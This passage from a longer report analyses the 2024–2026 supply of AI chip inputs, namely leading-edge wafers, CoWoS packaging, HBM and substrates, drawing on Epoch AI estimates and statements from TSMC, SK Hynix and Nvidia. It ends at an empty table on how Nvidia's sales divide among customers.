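TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch uses year-end figures from the industry site SemiWiki and from TrendForce. Capacity was 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, according to these figures. Epoch estimates the months in between by linear interpolation.

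The model estimates the size of the HBM market by dividing a supplier's revenue by its market share. Micron, for example, reported nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue in its fourth fiscal quarter of 2025. A 20% market share would imply a world market of about $10 billion for that quarter, and a 25% share would imply about $8 billion. The shares come from Counterpoint Research, and any error in them makes the quarterly estimates wrong too. The annual totals are better supported, because Micron has put the market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs independently estimated $36 billion for 2025.

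With these supply figures, the million B300s look like this:

| Input | Needed for a million B300s | World supply, Q4 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 5 nm family | 50,000 | 640,000 | 8% |
| CoWoS wafers | 70,000 | about 200,000 | 35% |
| HBM | $4.5 billion | $11.2 billion | 40% |

The B300s' share of logic wafers is small partly because phones, PCs and networking equipment also use these wafers. Even under the pessimistic assumption that only half the dies worked, the B300s would need about 70,000 wafers, or 11% of supply.

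The HBM share is measured by dollar value, so it is sensitive to errors in the assumed memory price. World supply comes from suppliers' revenue, while demand is the number of gigabytes multiplied by that assumed price. If the B300's memory cost $12 per GB, the same chips would take 32% of the market instead of 40%. Measuring by value also gives buyers of the newest and most expensive memory a larger share than measuring by capacity would.

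### Chips that the sales figures leave out

Inputs are used some time before the finished chip is sold, so Epoch moves part of each quarter's demand back to the quarter before. The delay for logic is ten weeks of a 13-week quarter, so the model assigns 10/13 of the logic to the quarter before the sale and the rest to the quarter of the sale. If Nvidia sold 1.3 million B300s in one quarter, the dies for a million of them would count against the previous quarter's supply. For packaging and memory, the model assigns two thirds to the quarter before the sale and one third to the quarter of the sale.

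This leaves a gap at the end of 2025, because manufacturers had by then already used the inputs for many chips sold in early 2026. For Nvidia, the researchers fill the gap using its balance sheet. At the end of January 2026 the company held $21.4 billion of inventory: $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. The researchers attribute 70–80% of this to data-centre GPUs and divide that amount by the cost of making each chip, because accountants value inventory at cost. An H200 costs Nvidia about $3,480 in components, according to Epoch. Dividing by its selling price instead would give about an eighth as many chips.

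Estimating the inputs used by unfinished chips requires a further assumption, since some have used a logic wafer but no packaging or memory yet. Because testing and cutting take much less time than packaging and final assembly, Epoch infers that about 70% of the unfinished chips have entered packaging. It counts nearly all of their inputs in the fourth quarter of 2025, which overstates demand in that quarter because Nvidia's financial year ended almost four weeks into 2026.

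AMD had already reported its sales for early 2026, so Epoch uses those and adds finished chips that were still unsold at the end of March. AMD held $2.5 billion of finished goods but did not say how much of that was Instinct accelerators, so Epoch estimates the share at 15% to 70%. Google's and Amazon's manufacturing partners hold the unfinished chips, so these chips don't appear in either company's accounts. Epoch instead projects Google's early 2026 production from Broadcom's revenue guidance and Amazon's from the growth of Trainium2. The researchers have no figure for memory that the partners bought in advance, so they think the model probably understates both companies' demand.

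Export controls created another group of missing chips. In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and the company wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Dividing that amount by Epoch's estimate of the component cost per chip gives 600,000 to 700,000 H20s. Press reports gave the same range, which supports Epoch's estimate unless the reporters calculated the range from the same write-off.

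A model that counted only sold chips would omit those H20s and overestimate spare packaging capacity during the shortage. Nvidia finished most of them between January and April 2025, so almost all their inputs came from the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, when packaging was scarcest. If 25 to 30 of these smaller packages fit on a wafer, 650,000 H20s would have used 22,000 to 26,000 CoWoS wafers, or around a tenth of TSMC's capacity in those two quarters.

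AMD wrote off $800 million of its MI308X chips, which faced the same problem, and later reversed $360 million of the write-off when it obtained licences and sold some of the chips. Epoch counts the whole batch when AMD made it and excludes the later sales to avoid double counting.

The 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock are harder to date, because nobody outside Nvidia knows when it made them. Epoch guesses that Nvidia finished 45% of them in the third quarter and spreads the rest over the year. Their HBM is worth about $1.5 billion at $15 per GB, so assigning a third of the chips to the next quarter instead would change each quarter's estimated HBM use by about 5% of supply.

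### Packaging eased while memory tightened

Epoch's totals for the four American designers show how different the three inputs were in 2025.

| Input | Spending, 2024 ($ billion) | Spending, 2025 ($ billion) | Share of world supply, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 12.1 | 31.5 | about 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | 4.0 | 8.3 | about 87% |
| Leading-edge logic | 3.1 | 7.0 | about 10% |
| Other parts | 2.8 | 5.3 | not estimated |
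| Total | 22.0 | 52.1 | |

In 2024 the four had used about 66% of HBM and 7.1% of leading-edge logic. Memory's share of spending on chip components also rose, from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the later share between 54% and 73% even if all the component costs are wrong in the least favourable directions.

Nvidia accounts for most of the change. Its share of HBM rose from 46% to 69%, while its share of CoWoS rose only from 53% to 59%. The main reason is the B300's larger memory, but export controls on HBM also pushed Chinese buyers out of the market. Epoch doesn't separate the two effects, but its totals allow a rough division. Between 2024 and 2025, the four designers' HBM spending rose by about $19 billion. The market grew by nearly $17 billion, and other buyers' purchases fell by less than $3 billion. New production therefore supplied about six times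 as much of the designers' extra memory as the drop in other buyers' purchases did.

The limit moved during the period, as the quarterly shares for the same four companies show.

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS | Share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) concludes that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory then replaced it. The overall pattern is probably right, but the dates are less certain than the table suggests. The CoWoS share fell from 99% in the first quarter of 2025 to 83% in the second. Linear interpolation between year-end figures raises estimated capacity by about 19% between those quarters, which would explain the whole fall without any change in demand. If TSMC added its new lines later in the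 year, packaging stayed in short supply for longer. The 97% figure for HBM at the end of 2025 depends heavily on how Nvidia's January inventory is treated.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis gives different figures for 2025, about 12% for logic and over 90% for CoWoS. Most of the difference comes from the supply figure in the denominator. The earlier analysis assumed that TSMC finished the logic 16 weeks before sale rather than ten, and compared demand with a blend of one third of 2024's supply and two thirds of 2025's. That blend comes to 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, whereas the newer quarterly table adds up to 3.8 million for 2025. Twelve per cent of the smaller supply is about 400,000 wafers, which is 10.5% of the larger one. A similar shift in the supply figure explains the gap for packaging.

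The 2026 announcement gives about 11% for logic in both 2024 and 2025. That is close enough for 2025, but the methodology gives 7.1% for 2024. All these figures support the same conclusion about logic, but anyone quoting one should say which supply period it uses.

### The HBM that the four designers did not buy

Epoch AI's tables use the label "Other" for the residual, the supply that the model cannot assign to the four designers. Epoch AI says it may include purchases by designers outside the model, idle capacity, stocks held by suppliers' partners, and error. If estimated demand exceeds estimated supply, the table shows a residual of zero, even though one of the estimates must be wrong. For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI puts the chance of this at about 5% for HBM and close to zero for CoWoS. Estimates for single quarters are much less reliable.

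The best evidence that the residual can reflect purchases by real buyers comes from the last quarter of 2024, when the four designers did not account for about $2.65 billion of the $7.5 billion HBM market. The unexplained amount fell to $940 million in the next quarter.

Between those quarters, the US government restricted sales of HBM to China. It announced the controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China in that month. Epoch assumes that most were 16 GB stacks, the size in Huawei's Ascend 910B, at $12 to $15 per GB:

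7 million stacks × 16 GB × $12–15 = $1.3–1.7 billion

That would explain between half and two thirds of the residual, or 76–95% with 24 GB stacks at the same prices. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also heard from industry sources that Huawei had a large stock of HBM. According to a TrendForce summary, the think tank suggested that Huawei had bought much of that stock from Samsung before the controls, possibly through shell companies. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, which may overlap.

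China's purchases match the change in the residual well, but match its size less well. According to Epoch, the four designers used 64–68% of HBM in every quarter of 2024, so about a third was already unexplained before the December rush. Over the whole year the residual was about $6.3 billion. Patel and colleagues estimate that China bought a total of 13 million stacks from all suppliers, which would have cost $2.5–3.1 billion on Epoch's assumptions. Even if China made all of those purchases in 2024, at least half the year's residual would remain unexplained. Other chip designers could account for some of it, as could an overestimate of the market or an underestimate of what the four designers bought.

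A residual can therefore point to a large buyer researchers aren't tracking, especially when it moves sharply around a known event, but it can't identify that buyer. Epoch needed a separate estimate of Samsung's shipments to connect the missing HBM with China.

### When heavy use means a shortage

A high share shows who bought an input, but it doesn't by itself show that suppliers could not have made more. For CoWoS, the model compares demand with the capacity of the packaging lines, so a share of 98% means the lines had little room left. The HBM and logic figures are based on revenue, so they include only what suppliers sold. If memory makers had left a fifth of their lines idle in late 2025, the four designers' share of HBM would still have been 97%. HBM also has few uses outside AI accelerators, so a handful of accelerator designers would buy most of it even during a glut.

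The case for a memory shortage therefore depends on how buyers and sellers behaved. *Export Controls and HBM*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that SK Hynix and Micron had sold out their HBM production until late 2025. Nvidia told investors that it was ordering early to secure components with long delivery times. According to Epoch AI, large customers have since reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the lithography machines inside them. These offers are stronger evidence of a shortage than the 97% figure, because companies don't usually buy machinery for a supplier that can already fill their orders.

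For logic, most of the 90% that the four accelerator designers didn't use went to other customers, so it wasn't spare. Epoch thinks Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than all four designers together. Customers that have reserved wafers under contract can keep them, even if the accelerator designers' share is small.

Epoch says that factories were already using most of their logic capacity, but calls logic a "softer constraint" because accelerator designers could outbid other customers for it. The figures support this view. To make 50% more chips in 2025, the four designers would have needed about 190,000 more logic wafers, which is 5% of world supply. They would also have needed about 280,000 more CoWoS wafers, but other customers and any idle lines together accounted for only about 80,000, so the designers could not have obtained enough packaging by outbidding others.

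Whether they could have outbid others for logic wafers depends on how TSMC allocates them. On its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC described its pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic", and its finance chief said that recent price increases had only just covered inflation in its costs. The trade site All About Industries reports that TSMC intends to keep prices stable although its factories are full. A supplier that prices this way rations wafers by choosing customers, so the wafer price can stay stable during a severe shortage, and a high bid might not get a designer more wafers.

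Lead times are more informative in such a market. On the same call, chief executive C.C. Wei said that TSMC now works with customers at least two to three years ahead, and that a new factory takes two to three years to build. TSMC's planned $52–56 billion of investment in 2026 would add almost nothing to output that year. Wei also said that cloud companies had told him TSMC's silicon was their bottleneck. Two months earlier, he had estimated that leading-edge capacity was about three times short of what major customers planned to use, according to Tom's Hardware. The estimate probably exaggerates the shortage, because plans are not firm orders and customers tend to ask for more than they need when they expect rationing. Even so, it makes a large reserve of free wafers unlikely.

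Some of this evidence concerns the start of 2026, when accelerator designers were moving to 3 nm. By March, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) described 3 nm capacity as full, so that one customer could get more only if another gave some up. That does not prove that logic was equally tight a year earlier. An analyst on TSMC's call said that supply had limited its AI customers since 2024, but he did not distinguish between wafers and packaging. For most of 2025, the evidence still suggests that packaging and then memory were the tighter limits, although one customer could get more logic only if another got less.

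Combining different products into one pool can also hide a shortage. The logic estimate adds 3 nm and 5 nm wafers together, but a chip designed for one process cannot move to the other without a redesign. Nvidia's 2025 chips all used the 5 nm family, and they took about 12% of that family's wafers, compared with 7.4% of the combined pool. In packaging, stocks of the older CoWoS-S variant reportedly built up in mid-2025 while supply of CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, stayed tight. An overall CoWoS share of about 85% could therefore hide a shortage for Nvidia's main product.

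### How independent the comparisons are

Epoch compares its results with estimates from banks and research firms. The bank JP Morgan has published figures for CoWoS wafers:

| Designer and year | Epoch | JP Morgan |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 |

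Epoch's and JP Morgan's estimates for Nvidia and AMD are within 10% of each other. For Google, JP Morgan's estimates are higher than Epoch's by 37% in 2024 and 19% in 2025. JP Morgan's Google figures cover everything Broadcom packages, which may include Meta's chips. The bank does not publish its method, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap this explains. Global Semi Research estimates about 80,000 wafers for Google in 2025, almost exactly Epoch's figure.

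TrendForce puts Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, AMD's at 10%, Google's at 9% and Amazon's at 8%. Epoch's estimates are 69%, 7%, 8% and 6%. The estimates for each company are close, but TrendForce's leave 5% for everyone else, while Epoch's leave about 10%. The two sources therefore differ by a factor of two on the remainder, which is the most useful number for finding unknown buyers.

Some of the comparisons that Epoch AI calls independent are only partly so. Epoch takes its figures for CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025 from SemiWiki and TrendForce, uses them to calculate AMD's and Google's shares, and then checks those shares against SemiWiki's estimates. The estimate of how many wafers each designer needed may be independent, but the capacity figures are not.

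It can also be hard to find the original source of a number. A thread on SemiWiki's discussion forum about TSMC's wafer shortage repeats the Tom's Hardware article, so two citations may lead back to one original. TrendForce's news service is separate from its research team and collects reports from elsewhere. *TSMC Reportedly Plans 12 New Advanced Process and Packaging Fabs in Taiwan*, for example, repeats a story from the newspaper *Liberty Times*, so a citation of TrendForce may not refer to TrendForce's own research.

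Bank estimates also often reach the public second-hand. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that an account on X made public. Epoch's figures imply that Nvidia used roughly 74% of the four designers' logic wafers, close to the forecast's 77%, though shared sources may again explain part of the agreement.

TSMC's accounts provide a better test, and Epoch's figures match them less closely. TSMC said that AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens" percentage of its $122 billion revenue in 2025, or about $21–23 billion. Epoch's figures for logic and CoWoS add up to only $15.3 billion. TSMC also counts accelerators from designers outside the model, and it may charge more per wafer than Epoch assumes, but a gap of $5–8 billion is large. If the whole gap were leading-edge logic, accelerators would account for about a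 fifth of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm revenue, instead of the 11% that Epoch's spending figures imply. If TSMC leaves packaging out of its accelerator revenue, the share could be about a third. Either share would be far below those for HBM and CoWoS, but would mean that accelerators were already taking a substantial part of leading-edge logic in 2025.

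## Which inputs are scarce in 2026 and who has reserved them

In 2025 accelerator designers took about a tenth of the world's leading-edge wafers, and packaging and memory limited them more than logic did. By late 2026, 3 nm wafers had become scarce too. TSMC is building extra 3 nm factories, although it would normally have stopped expanding that process by now. SK Hynix describes its memory as effectively sold out through 2029, and Nvidia has promised its suppliers $390 billion.

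### Why 3 nm wafers ran short

Nvidia's 2025 chips all used TSMC's 5 nm family, while Apple and other designers of phone and PC processors took most of the 3 nm wafers. In 2026 the main accelerator families converged on 3 nm, as Chiam and colleagues describe. Nvidia moved to 3 nm with Rubin, Google with the TPU v7 and Amazon with Trainium3. AMD had already made the move with the MI350, and its MI400 combines 3 nm and 2 nm dies. A Rubin rack also needs 3 nm wafers for its general-purpose processors and some of its networking chips. Most phone and PC processors had not yet moved to 2 nm, according to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), so their designers wanted the same wafers as the accelerator companies.

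Between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, the 3 nm share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 28% to 33% and the 5 nm share fell from 35% to 28%, according to the earnings-call transcript in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). If wafers still bring in about 85% of TSMC's revenue, quarterly 3 nm revenue grew from $8 billion to about $13 billion in those nine months.

The number of wafers this represents is less certain. *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026), a release from the research firm IDC, gives TSMC's 3 nm target as 165,000 wafers a month and says that wafer prices rose by more than 5%. Adding 5% to the earlier estimate of $20,000 a wafer gives $21,000. At that price, $13 billion would buy more than 200,000 wafers a month, so either TSMC has already passed its target or the average 3 nm wafer costs well over $21,000.

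TSMC could not respond quickly because it lacked cleanroom, the filtered factory space needed before machines can be installed. Its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, although the boom in AI data centres began in late 2022. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its 3 nm lines at over 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of the year, partly by moving some processing steps to other factories. TSMC is also converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm. It plans to start production at a new 3 nm factory in Tainan in the first half of 2027 and at its second Arizona factory in the third quarter of that year. Another Tainan factory and one in Japan should follow in 2028. A completed wafer takes about ten weeks to become a sold accelerator, so these factories will add little to chip sales before late 2027.

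Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI products will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Epoch AI's figure of about 10% for 2025 is not directly comparable, because Chiam and colleagues count processors and networking chips for AI servers as well as accelerators, and they divide by 3 nm output alone rather than by 3 nm and 5 nm wafers combined.

Measuring against 3 nm output alone explains only part of the gap between Epoch's 10% and the 86% forecast. Epoch's 10% was about 380,000 wafers. Had they all been 3 nm wafers, they would have made up about 21% of a year's 3 nm output at the rate of late 2025. The rest has to come from growth, the additional types of chip, and phone processors moving to 2 nm. If 3 nm output is 165,000 wafers a month, 86% of it would be 1.7 million wafers a year, or 4.5 times Epoch's figure for 2025. Nvidia's data-centre revenue roughly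 doubled in the year to October 2026, and the company expects its total revenue to grow by a further 75% in its next financial year. Those two increases combined come to a little under four times, so the 86% forecast is plausible if demand grows about as fast as Nvidia hopes.

Accelerator designers could get more wafers if people bought fewer phones. According to Chiam and colleagues, phone processors account for about 437,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026, and a quarter of those would be enough for about 700,000 Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million TPU v7s. That is only about six Rubins per wafer, compared with roughly 20 B300s per 5 nm wafer, probably because the calculation includes the other 3 nm chips in a Rubin rack, assumes low early yields, or both.

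### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix told investors in October 2026 that its HBM and DRAM (the ordinary computer memory from which HBM is built) were effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026). The company was counting both its signed long-term agreements and demand that it was still discussing with customers. The signed agreements are with 14 large customers and cover more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028.

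Customers want more than twice what SK Hynix can supply, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). Some of that demand is probably inflated, although the company now takes deposits to make sure plans turn into orders. SK Hynix (2026) expects the shortage to last through 2030, but it benefits if customers believe this because it is negotiating contracts of up to five years.

SK Hynix may no longer be the largest HBM supplier. The research firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung's HBM revenue overtook SK Hynix's in the third quarter of 2026 (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). According to Chiam and colleagues, Micron, the third supplier, was behind both in March at making HBM4, the newest generation, at the speeds Nvidia wants. The fastest memory can therefore be scarcer than HBM as a whole. SK Hynix has also finished negotiating its HBM volumes and prices for 2027,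 which leaves little for chip designers that later need more.

Memory makers could in principle switch ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM. Chiam and colleagues estimate that if shipments of consumer devices fell by 25%, the memory freed would equal nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand, measured in bits. But HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would meet only about 27% of that demand. Their central forecast is a fall of 10–15%, and a 10% fall would free enough wafers to meet about 11% of HBM demand. Memory makers also have less reason to switch than they used to, because rising prices have brought profit margins on ordinary DRAM close to or above those on contracted HBM.

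Some customers are responding by using shorter stacks. A chip with eight stacks needs 96 memory dies if each stack has twelve, but only 64 if each has eight. The same supply of dies would then be enough for 50% more chips, each with a third less memory. 董 cites media reports that Nvidia is mixing in eight-die stacks. SK Hynix says the higher capacity of each die in its next generation, HBM4E, will make up for much of the loss. With shorter stacks, memory per chip may change within a single product family, in which case an estimate of HBM use based on the original specification would be too high.

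### CoWoS capacity and Nvidia's share of it

Analysts disagree about how scarce CoWoS packaging still is. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought the shortage was easing. They pointed out that TSMC plans its packaging lines around its 3 nm output, because extra packaging capacity is useless without dies to package. A month later, TrendForce expected a severe worldwide shortage of this type of packaging to ease only slightly by 2027. TSMC's finance chief said in October that CoWoS demand was still strong and promised sufficient capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). But Nvidia has since committed billions of dollars to packaging lines at other companies, which suggests it does not expect TSMC's to be enough.

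Capacity forecasts differ as well. Zeng reports a target of 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month, without a date. TrendForce expects TSMC to expand capacity by more than 60% by 2027. A 60% expansion from the 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month TSMC had at the end of 2025 would give 104,000 to 120,000. Both forecasts exclude the packaging firms that take TSMC's overflow.

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS orders by customer. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply that Nvidia used 59% of capacity, Google (which orders through Broadcom) about 13%, and AMD about 9%. Calculating a customer's share for 2026 requires dividing its estimated booking by an estimated capacity. Suppose Nvidia ordered 600,000 wafers for the year, and outside packagers processed 120,000 wafers in total, including 80,000 of Nvidia's. Suppose also that TSMC's capacity rose steadily from 70,000 wafers a month to either 90,000 or 125,000 by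 December.

| Nvidia's share of packaging in 2026 (illustrative) | TSMC reaches 90,000 a month | TSMC reaches 125,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's wafers at TSMC ÷ TSMC's output | 54% | 44% |
| All Nvidia's wafers ÷ all packagers' output | 56% | 47% |
| All Nvidia's wafers ÷ TSMC's output | 63% | 51% |

An analyst could describe the same order as anything from 44% to 63% of the market. The calculation in the bottom row is a mistake because it counts outside packagers in Nvidia's orders but not in the supply. Of the two legitimate choices, the capacity forecast matters more, moving Nvidia's share by about ten percentage points, while counting outside packagers in both orders and supply moves it by two or three. Multiplying year-end monthly capacity by twelve would also be a mistake, because the lines were still expanding during the year. For the higher forecast, it gives 1.5 million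 wafers, 28% more than the lines could have processed.

Wafer counts are also becoming a worse guide to the number of accelerators, because packages are getting bigger. According to *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026), TSMC already mass-produces CoWoS packages 5.5 times the size of the largest possible die, and for 2028 it plans packages 14 times the size of that die, with room for up to 20 HBM stacks. By area alone, a wafer has room for about 15 of the current packages but only about six of the planned ones, so TSMC could double its CoWoS capacity, switch to the larger packages and still produce fewer accelerators.

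### Package substrates

A CoWoS package sits on a substrate, a small multi-layer board that connects it to the server's circuit board. Manufacturers build up the layers with an insulating film called ABF and often reinforce them with T-glass, a glass cloth that barely expands when it heats up. TrendForce says the packaging shortage has spread to substrates and their materials. It says Nvidia secured T-glass and substrates early, while delays in securing critical components have limited the growth of Google's products.

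Nobody publishes a supply figure for substrates comparable to those for wafers or HBM, so the best evidence is the expansion Nvidia has arranged. The Taiwanese manufacturer Kinsus plans to raise the ABF substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and Kinsus aims to have all the new capacity by the third quarter of 2028, according to Trend's *NVIDIA expands manufacturing with Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung, SPIL, TSMC* (2026). Earlier agreements with Ibiden, Unimicron and others provide for a 2.5-fold increase in substrate capacity over three years. These deals are good evidence that Nvidia expects substrates to run short without new capacity, but weaker evidence of how many accelerators the shortage is delaying today.

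### How suppliers decide who gets what

TSMC plans its capacity years ahead, mostly with its customers. Chip designers fix most of their designs one to three years before production, so TSMC can see which process each customer will need. It also talks to its customers' customers, and it now sends staff to American data-centre sites to check on construction and power supply. These inspections reduce the risk that TSMC will build factories for exaggerated orders. They also favour designers whose chips already have data centres ready for them.

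Customers can get an early place in the queue for a process by helping to develop it. TSMC says more customers are helping to develop A14, which it plans to mass-produce in 2028, than were helping at the same stage of its 2 nm process. When supply still falls short, TSMC chooses which customers to serve. Chiam and colleagues say that in 2026 it clearly favours AI customers over consumer electronics, because each AI chip brings in more revenue and AI chips account for most of its growth. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who think the company has become more open about using its bargaining power.

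Memory makers rely more on contracts. SK Hynix's long-term agreements run for up to five years, let the price follow the market within a set range, and require deposits. The range protects both sides, but the buyer still has to commit money years before it knows how many accelerators it will sell.

In Nvidia's accounts, commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in the spring of 2026 to $279 billion in the summer and $390 billion at the end of October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

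| When the commitments fall due | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| November 2026 to January 2027 | 69 |
| Financial year to January 2028 | 203 |
| Financial year to January 2029 | 92 |
| Later | 26 |

The $203 billion is roughly what Nvidia should expect to spend on making its products that year. It forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for the current quarter, after $115.8 billion and $96.2 billion in the previous two. If this year's first quarter brought in $70–96 billion, 75% growth would take next year's revenue to $720–770 billion. At Nvidia's expected gross margin of 72–73%, the cost of those sales would be around $200 billion. The match is not exact, because some of the commitments will pay for factory capacity or for parts used in the following year's products, but Nvidia seems to have contracted for about a year's production before the year has started. It is also stocking up now,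 since the $69 billion due by January is nearly double the cost of goods implied by its forecast for the quarter.

The filings give much less detail about which inputs Nvidia has reserved. Nvidia attributes the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. The $160 billion in Tom's Hardware's August headline, *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*, is probably the rise in all commitments rather than a figure for memory alone, because it is exactly the difference between $119 billion and $279 billion. If memory accounts for at least half of the increase since the spring, Nvidia has promised memory makers more than $135 billion over several years. The entire HBM market was worth about $35 billion in 2025.

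That comparison exaggerates the growth in physical supply, because memory has become much more expensive. SK Hynix's revenue was more than four times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and its operating margin reached 80%, which higher output at the old prices would not have produced. Dividing Nvidia's commitments by 2025 memory prices would therefore greatly overestimate the number of accelerators. The commitments also don't show what share of any supplier's output Nvidia has reserved. Hardwareluxx gives a larger total of $518 billion, but that includes $102 billion of cloud contracts and data-centre leases.

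Nvidia also pays for factories directly. *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Nvidia agreed to give the American packaging firm Amkor a $1.5 billion prepayment to expand in Arizona. An October agreement for South Korea brought the total to nearly $3 billion. Nvidia is spending billions more on new lines at Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL), a Taiwanese packaging firm, which will reserve the contracted capacity for Nvidia.

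### Designers without a reservation

Small chip designers rarely announce what they failed to obtain, so we mostly have to infer that shortages hurt them. The best-documented example is Google, which is one of the world's richest companies but still ran short because it secured parts too late, according to TrendForce. A start-up has less to offer suppliers at every stage, since it can't show TSMC finished data centres, its orders are small, and a deposit on five years of memory might exceed all the money it has raised.

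Nvidia is absorbing higher component costs on orders it has already accepted, and expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% as a result. A designer that started with a 30% margin would find such increases much harder to absorb, particularly if it were competing on price with Nvidia's existing chips.

A company that wants its own chip can get manufacturing capacity through a supplier that has already reserved it. OpenAI developed its first accelerator with Broadcom, which already orders large volumes from TSMC for Google. This probably gets a newcomer capacity sooner, but the newcomer must pay Broadcom's margin and compete with Broadcom's other customers for whatever capacity Broadcom has reserved.

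Some chip designers are turning to other foundries. Samsung has a $16.5 billion long-term agreement with Tesla and orders for an Nvidia accelerator, the Groq 3 LPU, according to Zeng, and some large American designers are evaluating Intel's 18A-P process. But a design made for TSMC needs substantial rework before another foundry can produce it, and TrendForce puts Samsung and Intel behind TSMC in 3 nm manufacturing. Elon Musk's Terafab project would build a new chip factory. TSMC confirmed in October that it was discussing the use of that capacity, on condition that TSMC operates the plant, so the project may still depend on TSMC.

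### Packaging outside TSMC

Packaging is the easiest of the scarce inputs to buy elsewhere. Firms such as Amkor, ASE and ASE's subsidiary SPIL can do some or all of the steps in CoWoS. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia turned to Amkor to package H200s for China when it expected export licences. Zeng attributes ASE's recent growth mainly to individual steps that TSMC passes on, such as testing dies and mounting packages on substrates. This work frees capacity at TSMC, but it doesn't create a complete second source.

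Bridge packaging is another way around the shortage. Intel's version, EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), replaces the large interposer of CoWoS with small pieces of silicon set into the substrate only where two dies meet. Trainium and TPU chips are moving to EMIB to different degrees, according to Chiam and colleagues. AMD used a related design, the elevated fanout bridge, in its MI200 accelerators. It places the bridge above the substrate, so the substrate can be an ordinary one. TrendForce also lists FOEB, a similar fan-out bridge, among the technologies gaining adoption. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says CoWoS is still customers' first choice.

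EMIB shifts some of the difficulty to substrate makers, who have to produce a large, flat board with silicon bridges embedded at exact positions. They also need the same ABF film and T-glass that CoWoS customers are already competing for. A designer who switches to EMIB because CoWoS is full could therefore run short of substrates instead. The designer would also have to commit early, because a chip designed for an interposer cannot simply be moved to a bridge.

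Much of the new capacity at outside packagers will not be open to all chip designers. Nvidia is paying for new lines at SPIL, which should be ready by mid-2029 and are reserved for Nvidia. Extra packaging capacity also does not increase the supply of 3 nm dies or HBM. In 2024 and early 2025, when packaging was the main limit, an additional line could have increased accelerator output almost immediately. In late 2026, it mainly helps designers who already have wafers and memory waiting.

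## Which developers get the chips

Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, usually about half, but it doesn't publish a list of who owns its chips. To estimate ownership, Epoch AI divides that share among companies using analysts' estimates and checks the result against the companies' capital spending. Most of the leading developers rent their chips, so working out which developers use them takes further evidence.

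### Dividing Nvidia's sales among owners

The group of customers that Nvidia says provides about half of its data-centre revenue has changed. For the quarters that ended in January and July 2025, Nvidia attributed about 50% of this revenue to "large cloud service providers". Epoch takes these to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but not Meta, which had no cloud business. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia attributed slightly over 50% to "hyperscalers". Its finance chief said this meant the top five, which Epoch takes to include Meta. On that reading, the group gained one of Nvidia's biggest customers but its share of revenue barely changed, so the combined share of the other four must have fallen.

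Analysts at Bloomberg and Omdia have estimated how much each company buys. The table's last column shows the shares Epoch settled on for 2025.

| Company | Bloomberg: share of Nvidia's total revenue, to January 2025 | Omdia: Nvidia chips bought in 2024 | Epoch: share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
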